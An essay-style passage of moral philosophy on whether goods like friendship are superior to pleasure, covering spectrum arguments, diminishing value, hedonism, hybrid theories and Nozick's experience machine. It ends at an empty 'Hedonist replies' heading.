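Expressing a good's superiority by giving it infinite value has odd results. If friendship had infinite value, two friendships would be worth no more than one, and a 1 per cent chance of a friendship would be worth as much as a 99 per cent chance. Ranking options by friendship first and using pleasure only to break ties avoids both results. But exact ties almost never happen, so pleasure would hardly ever affect a decision.

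Superiority doesn't require infinite value or a tie-breaking rule if the value of further pleasure falls fast enough. Suppose the oyster's first year is worth 1, a thousand times as much as before, and each later year is worth 0.999 of the one before. After n years, the total is

1,000 · (1 − 0.999ⁿ).

The total value of the oyster's life is about 632 after a thousand years, and it never passes 1,000. Haydn's life, at 10,000, is therefore better than an oyster's life of any length, even though both have finite value.

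Not every decline has this effect. If the second year is worth a half, the third a third, and so on, the value of a year also falls towards zero, but the total grows without limit. The oyster then passes Haydn after a number of years that has 4,343 digits. If the decline is the same as in the formula but the first year is worth 20, the limit is 20,000 and the oyster passes Haydn after only 693 years. A limit on the value of pleasure protects other goods only if it is low enough, and it may be too high for the ecstasy that a future device might produce.

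A limit within each life also does little to restrain an agent that can create more lives. If the values of separate lives add up, eleven oysters that each approach a limit of 1,000 will together be worth more than Haydn after about 2,400 years. Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is the general result that, for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better one made up of many more people whose lives are barely worth living. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that someone can think mild pleasures never outweigh great ones within a life and still think that enough mildly pleasant lives outweigh a great one, or the reverse. A person who hopes to keep large numbers of simulated minds from outweighing friendship therefore needs a limit across lives too, and has to face the difficulties of a bound on the value of a whole universe.

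### A theorem about small steps

The main objection to superiority, which philosophers call a spectrum argument, connects very different goods through a series of small steps. Suppose a year in the Century of Ecstasy has a quality of 1,000 and a year in the Drab Eternity has a quality of just under 1. Almost anyone would prefer 200 years at 990 to 100 years at 1,000. The next step offers 400 years at about 980. If each step lowers the quality by 1 per cent and doubles the length, you reach the drab level after 688 steps, with a life of about 10²⁰⁹ years. If every step is an improvement, that life is better than the Century of Ecstasy.

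Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a theorem that makes clear what someone who rejects the conclusion has to accept. They consider a collection of goods that one can combine in any finite numbers, and assume that more of the same good is always better. The theorem also needs two assumptions about the relation "at least as good as":

- Completeness: of any two combinations, one is at least as good as the other.
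- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

In any finite sequence of goods, if the first is weakly superior to the last, then some good in the sequence is weakly superior to the next one.

To prove this, suppose 100 brilliant years are better than any number of drab years, and that middling years fall between the two in quality. If 100 brilliant years are also better than any number of middling years, then brilliant years are weakly superior to middling ones. If not, completeness implies that some number of middling years, say 500, is at least as good as the 100 brilliant ones. By transitivity, those 500 are better than any number of drab years, so middling years are weakly superior to drab ones. With more levels, repeating this reasoning leads to two neighbouring levels where the higher is weakly superior to the lower.

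In the example, then, anyone who ranks the Century of Ecstasy above every drab life, however long, must accept that at some level of quality, a certain number of years is better than any number of years that are 1 per cent less good. If nobody can believe that about any two neighbouring levels, a long enough drab life is better than the Century of Ecstasy.

The theorem holds for weak superiority but not for strong superiority. Suppose the first units of three goods are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each further unit of a good adds half as much as the one before. Any number of units of the worst good total less than 4, so one unit of the best good beats them all. Yet three units of the middle good total 5.25, which beats one unit of the best, and three units of the worst total 3.5, which beats one unit of the middle. The best good is therefore strongly superior to the worst, although no good in the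 sequence is strongly superior to the next.

This is possible because replacing each unit of the middle good with three units of the worst good can lower the total value. The three middle units are worth 5.25, but the nine that replace them are worth only 3.99. The total couldn't fall this way under Independence, which implies that swapping part of a whole for something at least as good never makes the whole worse. Ordinary addition satisfies Independence. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* uses the result to answer a spectrum argument about suffering. Even if enough of a slightly milder bad outweighs each bad in the series, it doesn't follow that enough of the mildest outweighs the worst.

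The weak form still holds at each step, as the theorem requires. Two units of the best good total 7.5, and no number of middle units can total more than 6. Two middle units total 4.5, which is more than any number of the worst units can total.

### What it costs to resist

At every level of quality, each further year could be worth less than the one before, as it was for the oyster. Suppose the first year at each level is worth its quality and each later year is worth 0.999 of the previous one. The Century of Ecstasy is then worth about 95,200, and the Drab Eternity never reaches 1,000. The first six doublings improve the life, and the sixth yields 6,400 years at a quality of 941, worth about 940,000 in total. At the seventh step the quality falls to 932, and no number of years at that level can be worth more than about 932,000, so the trade that seemed obviously good becomes bad once the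 life is 6,400 years long.

That is easier to accept than it sounds, since nobody has firm views about lives of 6,400 years. The formula's implications for an individual late in a long life are harder to accept. After 10,000 years, the oyster's entire eternal future is worth about as much as the first 17 days of its life, even if it enjoys every day as much as ever. If the badness of pain fades in the same way, a tyrant who has tortured an immortal victim for 10,000 years could continue forever and do less further harm than in the first three weeks. If it doesn't fade, a slight pain in every year will outweigh all the pleasure in a long enough life.

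A different reply keeps Independence and accepts a sharp break in the sequence. Under Independence, weak superiority is always strong superiority, so at some point a single year must be better than any number of years at the next level down. This is hard to believe when the pleasures differ only in strength, as with one year at a quality of 500 and an eternity at 495.

A break is more plausible where the sequence passes from one kind of good to another. Suppose Haydn were gradually turned into an oyster by removing the abilities that Socrates listed. At some stage he could no longer recognise a friend or follow a melody, and a pluralist might say that a category of value disappears at that point. But these abilities also fade by degrees, so for a break to occur there, the last dim recognition of a friend would have to be worth more than any amount of the goods that remain after it.

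Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that one could also accept weak superiority between neighbours and stop thinking of it as a radical difference. They find this more natural if well-being includes goods such as achievement than if it consists of pleasures that vary only in intensity. The drawback is that "superior" no longer implies "much better". In an earlier paper, *Millian Superiorities*, they report that they disagree about whether to revise the idea of superiority in some such way or to doubt that superior goods exist.

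Someone could instead reject completeness and say that certain combinations are incomparable, with neither at least as good as the other. This blocks the theorem, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a similar one that needs only transitivity. Suppose no amount of the last good in the sequence is better than a certain amount of the first. Then the same relation holds between two neighbours somewhere in the sequence. Someone who accepts incomparability can say that the dimmer years are not worse either, only incomparable. Many people would say this about a friendship and a large amount of pleasure, but it is much less believable about two pleasures that feel almost the same when one lasts a million times longer.

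A related reply is that "better" is vague. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing all of them does, and the 688 steps may mislead in the same way. Some logics allow statements to be partly true. In one common version, if each of the 688 claims falls short of complete truth by one part in 500, the conclusion can be completely false. But this result depends on how transitivity is stated when truth comes in degrees, and some versions leave the spectrum argument valid. In ordinary logic, a false conclusion means that at least one step is false, even if nobody can find it, so anyone who gives this reply must either accept that there is such a step or give up ordinary logic.

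Larry Temkin, an American philosopher, has argued that we should consider giving up transitivity. In his view, what matters in a comparison can depend on which options one compares. Length matters a great deal when two lives are nearly equal in quality, but quality decides the comparison between ecstasy and potatoes. Each of the 688 steps can then be an improvement even though the last life is worse than the first.

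This reply fits people's reactions better than the others do, but it also does the most damage to the idea of rational choice. No assignment of numbers can represent such a ranking, because each life would need a higher number than the one before it, and the first would need a higher number than the last. A maximiser would therefore have no greatest total to aim for. Someone who paid a cent for each improvement, and then a cent to exchange the last life for the first, would end up with the life they started with and $6.89 less. They could avoid this by foreseeing the cycle and refusing to trade, but then they would be turning down a life they consider better.

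The remaining option is to agree with McTaggart that a long enough oyster life is better than Haydn's. This keeps addition, completeness and transitivity, and gives up only the conviction that Haydn's life is always better. Each of the other replies gives up enough that this option is still reasonable. The spectrum argument is weaker for a pluralist than for a hedonist, though. It works best when every step changes the amount of a single quality, and nobody has described a series of steps from friendship to a pleasant sensation in which each loss is as clearly small as a 1 per cent drop in intensity.

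### Repetition and variety

Replies that rely on diminishing value need a reason why it diminishes. Jonathan Riley, a scholar of Mill, has argued that hedonists can't accept any decline, because every unit of pleasure contributes equally to a whole. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that this confuses a unit's share of the total with the amount it adds. If a first pleasure is worth 1 and each repeat adds half as much as the last, four of them are worth 1.875. Because the four are exactly alike, each has an equal share of about 0.47, but a fifth would add only 0.0625.

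That makes diminishing value consistent with hedonism but gives no reason to think that value does diminish. Boredom would be the obvious reason, but Crisp stipulates that the oyster enjoys its ten-millionth bask as much as its first. Pleasures that are better for being brief don't provide a reason either. *Hedonism Reconsidered* borrows an example of someone who enjoys a subtle whiff of scent but would be nauseated if it lingered. The later moments would feel worse, so they wouldn't be repeats of the same pleasure.

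Suppose a woman with severe amnesia hears the same concert every evening and is always as delighted as she was the first time. It would be strange to say that tonight's concert matters less because she has heard it a thousand times. Yet in planning your own life, you would probably prefer a thousand different good days to the same good day repeated a thousand times, even if you would never notice the repetition. The first judgment is about what an evening is like for the person who has it, and the second is about the life as a whole. Anyone who accepts both has to say that a life can lack something even though no moment in it does.

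Kraut gives an example that seems to support the second judgment. A three-year-old asks for a machine that will give her the uninterrupted experience of eating chocolate cake. Every two years she can choose again, and she always chooses cake because she has never known anything better. Kraut attributes her mistake to her narrow experience, since endless real cake without ill effects would leave her no better off than the machine would. But a thousand different desserts would not improve her life much either. She mainly lacks friends, stories and things to learn, and a pluralist can explain that without supposing the second year of cake was worth less than the first. A fairer test would be to repeat Haydn's best day for 10 million years, with his memory erased each night. That life would contain music and friendship, so any reluctance to choose it over his actual life would have more to do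 with the repetition.

If exact repeats add nothing, an engineer could still vary a happy program slightly each time it runs. How far that helps depends on what counts as a different pleasure. A thousand flavours at a hundred strengths would give 100,000 distinct hours, enough for about eleven years. If each ordered pair of those hours also counts as a new pleasure, there are 10 billion pairs, enough for more than two million years. Music gets its variety in much the same way, by combining a small number of notes. But a melody exists only for a listener who still remembers the first note when the second one sounds. An engineer who wanted that kind of variety would therefore have to build a mind with a memory, which would take more computing power to run than a bare sensation.

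## Whether pleasure is the only genuine value

Weighing friendship against a pleasant sensation assumes that friendship has value apart from how it feels, which hedonists deny. If they are right, there are no other goods for pleasure to outweigh. Someone trying to maximise pleasure would get it from whichever source required the fewest resources, and would treat a friend as one source among many.

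### The experience requirement

In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) thinks the best reason to be a hedonist is the experience requirement, the principle that something can benefit or harm you only if it changes what your experiences are like. If a colleague despises you but hides it so well that your life feels exactly the same, then according to this principle the contempt doesn't harm you.

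Many people find this obvious and many others don't, so Bramble supports it with an argument about death. He argues that if fame or success could benefit people without affecting their experiences, it could also benefit them after they died, which he thinks is impossible. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson had lonely, unhappy lives and became enormously famous afterwards. If that fame had benefited them, their lives would not have been so unfortunate after all, yet we still think of those lives as sad. Bramble admits that posthumous benefits might exist and always be small, but he can't think of a principled reason why they would be.

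The argument works best against goods that can arrive after death, such as fame. Only a living person can know something or be a friend, so a pluralist who values knowledge and friendship can explain why nothing benefits the dead without appealing to the experience requirement. A pluralist can also say that van Gogh's achievement was complete when he finished his paintings, and that his life was sad despite them because it lacked so much else.

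To get from the experience requirement to hedonism, Bramble also takes for granted that if only experiences matter, then only their pleasantness and painfulness matter. But someone could think that novelty, understanding or a sense of beauty makes an experience more valuable without making it more pleasant. Such a person might watch a harrowing film instead of a cheerful one and consider the evening better spent, though less enjoyable. They wouldn't object to a convincing simulated life, but they wouldn't want to swap it for a single pleasant sensation.

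### Knowing that pleasure is good

Rawlette argues in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* that we can observe the goodness of pleasure directly. She imagines a scientist listing every quality of human experience. After recording the colours, sounds and smells, the scientist finds two qualities describable only as "good" and "bad". Rawlette thinks we get our idea of intrinsic goodness from experiences like these. She concludes that being pleasant and being intrinsically good are the same thing by definition.

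The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore objected to definitions of this kind in 1903. He argued that a thoughtful person can wonder whether pleasure is good but not whether it is pleasant, so "good" and "pleasant" don't mean the same thing. Rawlette replies that "good" has several senses. She thinks a torturer's pleasure is bad all things considered, because a disposition to enjoy torture does so much harm. But if it feels as good as the pleasure of nursing an injured bird, she thinks the two feelings have equal intrinsic value. According to her, nobody could sensibly say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way.

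She may be right about that sentence, but that shows at most that everything pleasant is good in some way. Her definition also implies that nothing else could be intrinsically good. A hedonist will think the sentence "Knowledge that nobody enjoys is good in itself" is false, but it still makes sense, which it wouldn't if "intrinsically good" just meant "pleasant". Feeling pleasure is therefore good evidence that pleasure has value, but no evidence that other things lack it.

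Some philosophers doubt that the goodness of pleasure or the badness of pain is in the feeling itself. Sharon Street holds that pain is bad because of the attitude we take to it, and Christine Korsgaard points out that lying down can make pain less horrible even though the sensations stay the same. Rawlette answers that people who have taken morphine or had certain brain operations can still feel the sensations but no longer mind them. She thinks they have lost a separate feeling of badness. She argues that they can't just have lost avoidance behaviour, because people sometimes pull away by reflex without consciously feeling pain. She also argues that the loss can't be of a plan to avoid the pain, because newborn babies feel pain and can't plan. But the patients might have lost a simpler attitude, such as dislike of the sensation, so these cases don't rule out a view like Street's.

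### Explaining the other values away

Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is valuable in itself, have to explain why so many people think friendship and knowledge are too. One explanation is habit. Children learn that friends and success bring pleasure, and they eventually want these things for their own sake, just as a miser comes to want money. Another is natural selection. Ancestors who cared about their allies and wanted to know where predators were left more descendants, whether or not alliances and knowledge have any value in themselves. Bramble notes that several philosophers, including Crisp and Peter Singer, have used explanations of this kind to dismiss the common view that a life on Nozick's experience machine would be missing something.

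Neither explanation shows that the belief is false. A girl might start learning mathematics to please her father and later realise that it is worth knowing. To debunk a belief, we have to show that we would hold it whether or not it was true, and that we have no independent evidence for it.

But this kind of debunking argument can also be used against the value of pleasure. An animal that was indifferent to pleasure and pain would have left few descendants, so evolution would have led us to value pleasure even if it were worthless. Street uses similar reasoning against every theory on which values are independent of our attitudes, including those about the value of pleasure.

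A hedonist can reply that evolution explains why sugar feels good and mud doesn't, but that we know pleasure is good from feeling it. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on Rawlette's claim that we observe pleasure's goodness directly. People who reject that claim have no reason to trust their belief that pleasure is valuable more than their belief that friendship is. The reply also works only if the goodness is in the feeling itself. If a feeling counts as pleasure only because we want it, evolution shaped that desire just as it shaped our desire for friends.

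### What a device would have to produce

What pleasure consists of also affects how cheaply a device could produce it. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, finds two accounts of pleasure in the work of the classical utilitarians. Bentham thought that all pleasures share a pleasant feeling that one can't analyse further. The other account defines pleasures by our reaction to them. James Mill, John Stuart Mill's father, described one sensation whose length he didn't care about, another that he would end instantly if he could, and a third that he would like to prolong, which he called a pleasure.

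The main reason to prefer the second account is that pleasures feel so different from one another. The American philosopher Fred Feldman compares the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing with the cold, invigorating pleasure of a beer on a hot day, and says that they don't feel at all alike. If so, they must have something else in common that makes them both pleasures.

Bramble replies that we are bad at observing our own experience. He borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Haybron, in which someone has stopped noticing the whine of a broken refrigerator. When it goes quiet, they realise that they have a headache and that the noise had been unpleasant all along. If people can overlook that discomfort, they could also overlook a quality that all pleasures share. This is possible, but it fits badly with Rawlette's argument, which requires that we plainly observe the goodness of pleasure.

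Rawlette offers some evidence for a shared quality. The physiologist Michel Cabanac and others found that people can rate very different pleasures and displeasures on one scale, and that their later choices tend to produce the highest total. But people could also do this by rating how much they want each experience, even if the experiences have no feeling in common.

If Bentham is right, pleasure can occur by itself. A device would then need to produce only one feeling, in a mind that might have no memories, beliefs or desires. This is the easiest case for the argument that cheap, unlimited pleasure outweighs all other values.

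Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, argues instead that a sensation is a pleasure because the person having it wants it. The person must want it for its own sake, since someone cleaning a wound with alcohol may want to feel the sting as a sign that the alcohol is working, but the sting isn't pleasant. That still isn't enough, because a man can long for the taste of a cereal he loved as a child and then find it sickly when he tries it. Heathwood concludes that a sensation is a pleasure at a given time if, and only if, the person wants that very sensation, at that time and for its own sake.

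Heathwood's account implies that a sensation can stop being a pleasure without changing. If an electrode produces the same tingle all day and the patient stops desiring it at noon, the tingle is not a pleasure that afternoon. Someone selling pleasure would have to maintain the desire as well as the sensation. This desire also differs from Berridge's "wanting". A patient might press a button constantly without desiring the sensation it causes, and on Heathwood's account would then get no pleasure from it.

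But if engineers could control desires, Heathwood's account might make pleasure even easier to produce, because almost any sensation would do. He discusses a case of Feldman's in which a researcher studies dizziness by making himself dizzy and gradually comes to want the feeling for its own sake. Feldman thinks the dizziness may still be unpleasant. Heathwood thinks the researcher must find it pleasant, however odd that seems to the rest of us, just as Heathwood himself enjoys vindaloo that his mother finds painful. On this view, an engineer could pick the sensation that took the least computing power and build a mind that wanted it intensely.

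Feldman thinks pleasure is an attitude, the one people have when they are pleased about something. This attitude doesn't always come with a pleasant feeling. Heathwood, for example, says he is pleased that the Red Sox won the World Series but feels no pleasant sensation when he thinks about it. Feldman counts a sensation as pleasant if the person is pleased to be having it.

An attitude of this kind needs an object. To be pleased that you have made a scientific discovery, you have to believe that you made one. A commenter on *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* doubted that a pill could reproduce the joy of discovery, because "your mental tongue would probe for your accomplishment and find nothing". The pill would also have to supply a false belief and enough false memories to make it convincing, which could be almost as hard as simulating a life. But the object can be very simple. A mind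 could be pleased just to be having a warm sensation, which requires no false beliefs and little thought.

Bramble argues that hedonists who accept the experience requirement have to agree with Bentham that pleasure is a feeling. If pleasure depended on desire, a change in what you want could change your well-being while your experience felt the same, which the requirement rules out. So the hedonist with the best argument for the experience requirement has to accept the kind of pleasure a device could most easily produce.

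But Bramble thinks a pleasure exactly like one you have already had adds nothing in itself to how well your life goes. If a woman enjoys her morning coffee in exactly the same way every day, the later cups benefit her only indirectly, for example by relaxing her or keeping her going until something new happens. A device that repeated one blissful hour for a century would then do hardly more for a person than the first hour did, and there would be a limit to how much pleasure could improve a single life.

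But Bramble treats pain the same way. His theory compares lives by the kinds of pain in them and the greatest degree of each kind. This implies that somebody's hundredth migraine, if it was exactly like an earlier one, didn't make her life any worse in itself. Few people who have migraines would agree. If repeated pains do count, a hedonist needs some other reason to say that repeated pleasures don't.

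### The case for several values

*Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* opens with a conversation between Yudkowsky and the futurist Greg Stock. Stock predicted that pills would simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be far more fun than science. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said, "I'll make sure never to take them." Each was surprised by the other's attitude.

He gives an ordinary example to support his view that happiness isn't our only reason for acting. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, he may want the headache to end both for its own sake and because that would help him finish the post. He argues that to reduce all values to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only consequence that matters in every decision, not just that it matters in most of them.

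A commenter replied that if Yudkowsky values discovery and other people don't, that must be because valuing it makes him happy. The commenter then suggested calling a person's final reason for acting "happiness" by convention. But under that convention, the claim that everyone pursues happiness doesn't imply that everyone pursues pleasant feelings. Yudkowsky would be pursuing happiness in this sense when he refused the pill, and no pill could give it to him.

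His refusal shows only that he wants real discoveries, and a hedonist could say that he is giving up some of his own well-being to get them. That already matters to a maximiser that values discoveries, because the pill doesn't provide everything it wants. A pluralist needs a different kind of argument to show that discoveries are also good for the discoverer.

In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker tests whether a good itself makes a life go better by comparing two lives that are as similar as possible, except that one contains more of that good. If that life seems better for the person living it, and no other good explains the difference, the good passes. Pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy all pass. Hooker leaves out appreciating beauty and living a morally good life.

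Hooker describes an amateur detective who spends her last five years investigating a child's disappearance and dies wrongly believing that she has solved the case. Suppose another detective has the same experiences but does solve it. According to hedonism, their lives went equally well. Hooker's test suggests that the second life went better, because it contained an achievement and important knowledge that the first lacked.

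A hedonist can reject this judgment by appealing to the experience requirement or by trying to explain the judgment away. Since the requirement itself rests on intuitions about cases such as van Gogh's, neither side can prove its point to the other. But the hedonist is making the more ambitious claim, because hedonism is false if even one of the goods on Hooker's list has some value apart from pleasure.

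Pluralists can also explain why pleasure so often accompanies other goods. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described pleasure as a method for getting us to seek certain things. On this view, the joy of discovery is a signal that we have found something valuable, and triggering the joy on its own would not give us the discovery.

The comparison with pain shows where this explanation falls short. People who have lost an arm sometimes feel pain in it. The pain is a false sign, because there is no arm to damage, but it still hurts. Rawlette describes how the doctor Paul Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for people whose leprosy had destroyed the feeling in their hands and feet. When the patients ignored the signals, he tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, but they switched it off. The pain was a useful sign of danger, but they also minded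 it for its own sake. Pleasure could likewise be both a sign that something good has happened and good in itself. The pluralist's explanation gives us a reason to care about the discovery as well as the joy, but it doesn't show that the joy from a pill is worthless.

### Enjoyment of something worth enjoying

Yudkowsky thinks full value requires both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it. He wouldn't value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody would ever see them. He also wouldn't take the pill, because it provides joy without a discovery.

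In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He called such a whole an organic unity. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees and mere consciousness each have little or no value, but that the conscious appreciation of a beautiful object has a great deal. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit suggested that hedonists and their opponents might each have found half of the truth. Perhaps pleasure in worthless things has no value, and neither does knowledge or love without pleasure, but knowledge or love with pleasure in it is good.

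Philosophers call views like Parfit's hybrid theories. Woodard, in *Hybrid Theories*, contrasts them with pluralism, according to which each good can make a life better without the others. According to a typical hybrid theory, only one thing makes a life better, but it has to meet several conditions. For example, Kagan (2009), in *Well-being as enjoying the good*, argues that people are well off when they have objective goods and take pleasure in them. How well off they are depends on the amount of pleasure, the value of the goods and the degree to which they possess them.

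The simplest way to represent such a theory is to multiply:

value = enjoyment × worth of the object.

Suppose an evening with a friend has an enjoyment of 5 and a worth of 8, which multiply to give a value of 40. An hour on a pleasure device has an enjoyment of 1,000, but the person is enjoying nothing of any worth, so its value is zero. A million such hours also have a value of zero. However cheap the device is, an agent who values things this way has no reason to use it.

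It matters that the value is exactly zero, because a low enough price can make up for any reduction that leaves some value. *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism* (Berkovski, 2012) discusses a rule adapted from Feldman that only reduces the value of certain pleasures. A pleasure counts in full if it is about something real, but if it is about something that isn't the case, the rule multiplies its intensity by a number well below 1. Berkovski argues that someone who accepts this rule is no longer a hedonist, because facts outside the mind then affect how well a life goes.

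Moore's idea has the same weakness if bare pleasure keeps a little value of its own. Even if bare pleasure is worth nothing, the formula still allows easily produced enjoyment to add a lot of value. Counting blades of grass might have a value of 0.01. If a drug raised someone's enjoyment of it to 5,000, an hour of counting would be worth 50, more than the evening with a friend. The drug could also make the person enjoy the evening a thousand times as much, which would raise its value to 40,000. An agent with these values would still want some real goods, but it might need only one friend and an enormous supply of the drug.

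A hybrid theorist could avoid this by requiring the enjoyment to come from the good itself, so that enjoyment caused by a drug doesn't count. Woodard reports that Kagan considers such a requirement and finds it hard to state. Robert Adams, who holds a similar theory, describes a woman swimming the English Channel who is cold, tired and anxious for most of the swim and enjoys the achievement only afterwards. The requirement would have to count her later enjoyment but exclude the drug's. The theorist could instead let the worth of the object limit how much enjoyment counts. If the value were the smaller of the two numbers, the evening with a friend could never be worth more than 8.

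Pain is also a problem for the formula. If pleasure in nothing has zero value, pain about nothing should too. But the pain in a missing arm is plainly bad for the person who has it. A hybrid theorist therefore has to explain why pain about nothing counts when pleasure in nothing doesn't.

### Whether bare pleasure is better than nothing

The hedonist can also deny that bare pleasure is worthless. Woodard asks us to compare two lives. One contains many pleasures taken in worthless things, and nothing else of value. The other is the same but without the pleasures. The first life seems at least somewhat better. He also quotes Hooker's example of Ajay, who has some success in pursuing worthwhile goals. When somebody introduces Ajay to a drink that he can savour every night before bed, his life seems to become slightly better, even though the drink has nothing to do with his goals.

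A hybrid theorist can insist that Ajay is no better off. Woodard points out that hedonists similarly deny that an achievement benefits someone who doesn't enjoy it, and philosophers don't usually regard that as a decisive objection to hedonism. But it is hard to believe that Ajay's enjoyment doesn't benefit him at all. The theorist could instead say that a good drink is worth enjoying. That would mean Ajay is better off, but it would also mean that a pleasant taste has a little worth, and an engineer could then produce intense enjoyment of pleasant tastes.

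So bare pleasure probably has some value, as the hedonist rightly says. But Hooker, who invented Ajay, is a pluralist who thinks that pleasure can make a life better without help from other goods, and that friendship and achievement can too. A pluralist who agrees with him needs some way to protect friendship other than declaring pleasure worthless, such as arguing that each further pleasure is worth less than the last. Ajay's drink doesn't count against that argument, because it is one small pleasure in a life that already contains worthwhile pursuits. We can learn little from it about what a thousand drinks would add, or whether they could replace those pursuits.

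## What the experience machine shows about hedonism

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) described a case in which pleasant experiences completely replace a person's real pursuits. Neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while you float in a tank. You choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library of other people's lives, and come out for ten minutes or ten hours to make each new choice. While in the tank, you believe it is all really happening. Other people can plug in too, so you don't need to stay out to look after them. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life, and he expected you to refuse.

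Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug into the machine. First, we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Second, we want to be a certain kind of person, and he thought there was no fact about whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave, kind or witty. Finally, the machine would confine us to a world made by people, and many of us want to stay open to something deeper. He thought this explained why people disagree strongly about psychoactive drugs, which some see as small experience machines and others as a route to a deeper reality.

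Nozick also imagined machines that could supply what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine would turn you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result that you would have produced. Nozick thought that nobody would use the transformation machine to become brave and then enter the experience machine, so something must matter besides our experiences and our character. He was most disturbed that the machines live our lives for us, and he suggested that we want to live our own lives, in contact with reality.

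Each machine in the series removes one objection to the machine before it. This is a good method only if people refuse each machine for a new reason, but someone who distrusts strange machines would refuse them all for the same reason.

Nozick revisited the case in *The Examined Life* (1989), this time with a machine you plug into for the rest of your life. He asked whether plugging in would be the best life possible, or tied for best, and not just better than a life of torture. It would have to be if all that matters is how a life feels. He also gave an example without a machine. Few parents would want their children to have happy lives that depended on deception, with critics who secretly laughed at their art and a partner who secretly had affairs, even if the children never found out.

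### From refusing the machine to being worse off in it

Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, argues that a common argument against hedonism, that it must be false because most of us would refuse the machine, confuses two senses of "matters". Something can matter to me because I care about it, as when it matters to me whether it rains today, or it can matter because it makes a life go well. Refusing the machine shows that we care about something besides experience, but hedonism is a claim about what makes a life go well.

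What people want might still be good evidence of what benefits them. Silverstein tests this by imagining that tobacco companies add a chemical to cigarettes that makes almost everybody want to smoke for its own sake. The smokers get no pleasure from it, neglect everything else and turn down a cure. Despite this widespread desire, it is hard to believe that smoking is good for them. The woman with the thalamic electrode, who used it all day and begged her family to limit her access, suggests that real people can have desires somewhat like this.

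People can also refuse something they believe would be good for them. A father might think he would be far better off in the machine but stay out because his children would miss him. Yudkowsky's refusal of the pill may have been a choice of this kind.

Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reconstructs the objection without relying on anyone's choice:

1. Plugging in would not be best for you.
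2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for you.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

This argument is valid, so a hedonist has to reject one of the first two claims. Bramble reads Nozick as asking what we would choose only in order to prompt the judgment in the first claim. That fits Nozick's 1989 statement that a connection to reality is "important whether or not we desire it" and that we desire it because it is important. Feldman doubts that the 1974 text contains any such argument, because it never mentions well-being. He may be right, but hedonists need to answer the argument even if Nozick didn't make it.

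Bramble's version avoids some practical objections. You might refuse to plug in because you fear that the machine will break down or that its operators will turn evil, because electrodes disgust you, or because of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer your present situation because it is the present one. But we can ask instead about somebody who plugs in and for whom nothing ever goes wrong. Most people still don't think that she has the best life available to her. The hedonist can reply that the same disgust or bias might distort this judgment too, but then has to explain how it affects our view of a stranger's life.

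The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* favours a more cautious argument, that most people value reality for its own sake and the best explanation is that reality is valuable. The argument's strength depends on how good the other explanations are.

### Two lives that feel the same

Some philosophers compare two complete lives instead of asking whether someone should choose to plug in. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, quotes a case by Eden Lin. Adam has a good life of the sort available in Western countries. Bill has exactly the same experiences, but in a machine. His mother died giving birth to him, a robot plugged him in straight away, and nobody else ever learns that he exists. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good, because they contain the same pleasures and pains at the same times. Lin thinks that Adam's is better.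 Crisp offers a similar pair of lives, which both seem from the inside to include writing a great novel and making scientific discoveries. He expects most people to recoil from the claim that the real one is no better.

Neither man has to leave a life he is used to, so status quo bias has less influence on the comparison. But Buscicchi finds a different fault, which he calls the freebie problem and credits to a 2018 talk by the philosopher Dan Weijers. Nobody can be completely certain that hedonism is true. Adam's life is as good as Bill's if hedonism is true, and better if reality matters too. Someone who chooses Adam's life therefore loses nothing and might gain something, so preferring it shows only that the person thinks reality might matter.

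Buscicchi compares this to buying a house. If someone prefers a house with health insurance to the same house without it, we learn almost nothing about how much they value insurance. We learn more if they prefer a medium-sized house with insurance to a big house without it, because they have given up space to get the insurance.

Suppose both lives contain 100 units of pleasure, and a woman thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that living in the real world is worth another 100. For her, the expected value of Adam's life is 101, so she prefers it to Bill's. If Bill's life had 102 units of pleasure, she would prefer his. She is almost a hedonist, but in the original comparison she makes the same choice as someone who cares about reality above everything else.

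The problem also affects Hooker's two detectives, who have the same experiences although only one solves the case. But it is more serious for choices than for judgments. The woman would choose Adam's life, but if you asked her whether it was better, she would say "probably not". Someone who confidently answers "yes" isn't just taking a chance with nothing to lose. Most people also react much less strongly to other things that have a small chance of mattering. They might admit that fame after death could be good for a person, without thinking that van Gogh had a much better life than an equally miserable, forgotten painter.

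Philosophers disagree about the judgment itself, however. Bramble finds it much more intuitive that two such lives are equally good than that plugging in would be best for someone halfway through her life, so he thinks this version weakens Nozick's objection. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgments interfere, because only someone outside the machine can help others.

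Giving Bill more pleasure than Adam could avoid the freebie problem. If Adam's life still seemed better when Bill had 50% more pleasure, the judgment would show that reality has considerable weight, and nobody would have to leave a familiar life. Nozick's original case also offers extra pleasure in exchange for reality, an advantage over the versions that philosophers designed to replace it.

### Hedonist replies

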